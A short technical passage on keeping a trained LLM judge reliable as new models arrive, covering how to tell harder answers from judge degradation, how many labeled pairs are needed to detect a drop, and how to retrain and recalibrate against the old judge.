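When a new model arrives, the developer should run both the trained judge and its base model on the new pairs. If both lose 4 points of accuracy, the new answers are probably harder to judge, and retraining on them may or may not help. If only the trained judge gets worse, its training is the more likely cause. With 400 old pairs and 400 new ones, a drop has to be about 6 points to stand out from chance, so the developer should label more pairs before paying to retrain over a smaller one.

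The developer can settle doubtful cases by labeling enough of the new answers to train a second judge, then comparing it with the old one on the same held-out pairs. This comparison showed clear gains in the shelf-life study.

For a full retrain, it makes sense to start again from the original base model and use both old and new pairs. Singh and colleagues got better results from starting again than from a short update, though they trained only on newer answers, not a mixture. The new training set should also include the kinds of pair that exposed the old judge's faults, with separate examples kept in the held-out set.

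Verdicts from the old and new judges aren't directly comparable. The developer should keep the old judge and run both on at least one shared batch to see how much each system's win rate changes. If the ranking of the systems changes, the developer should also rejudge the earlier comparisons with the new judge.
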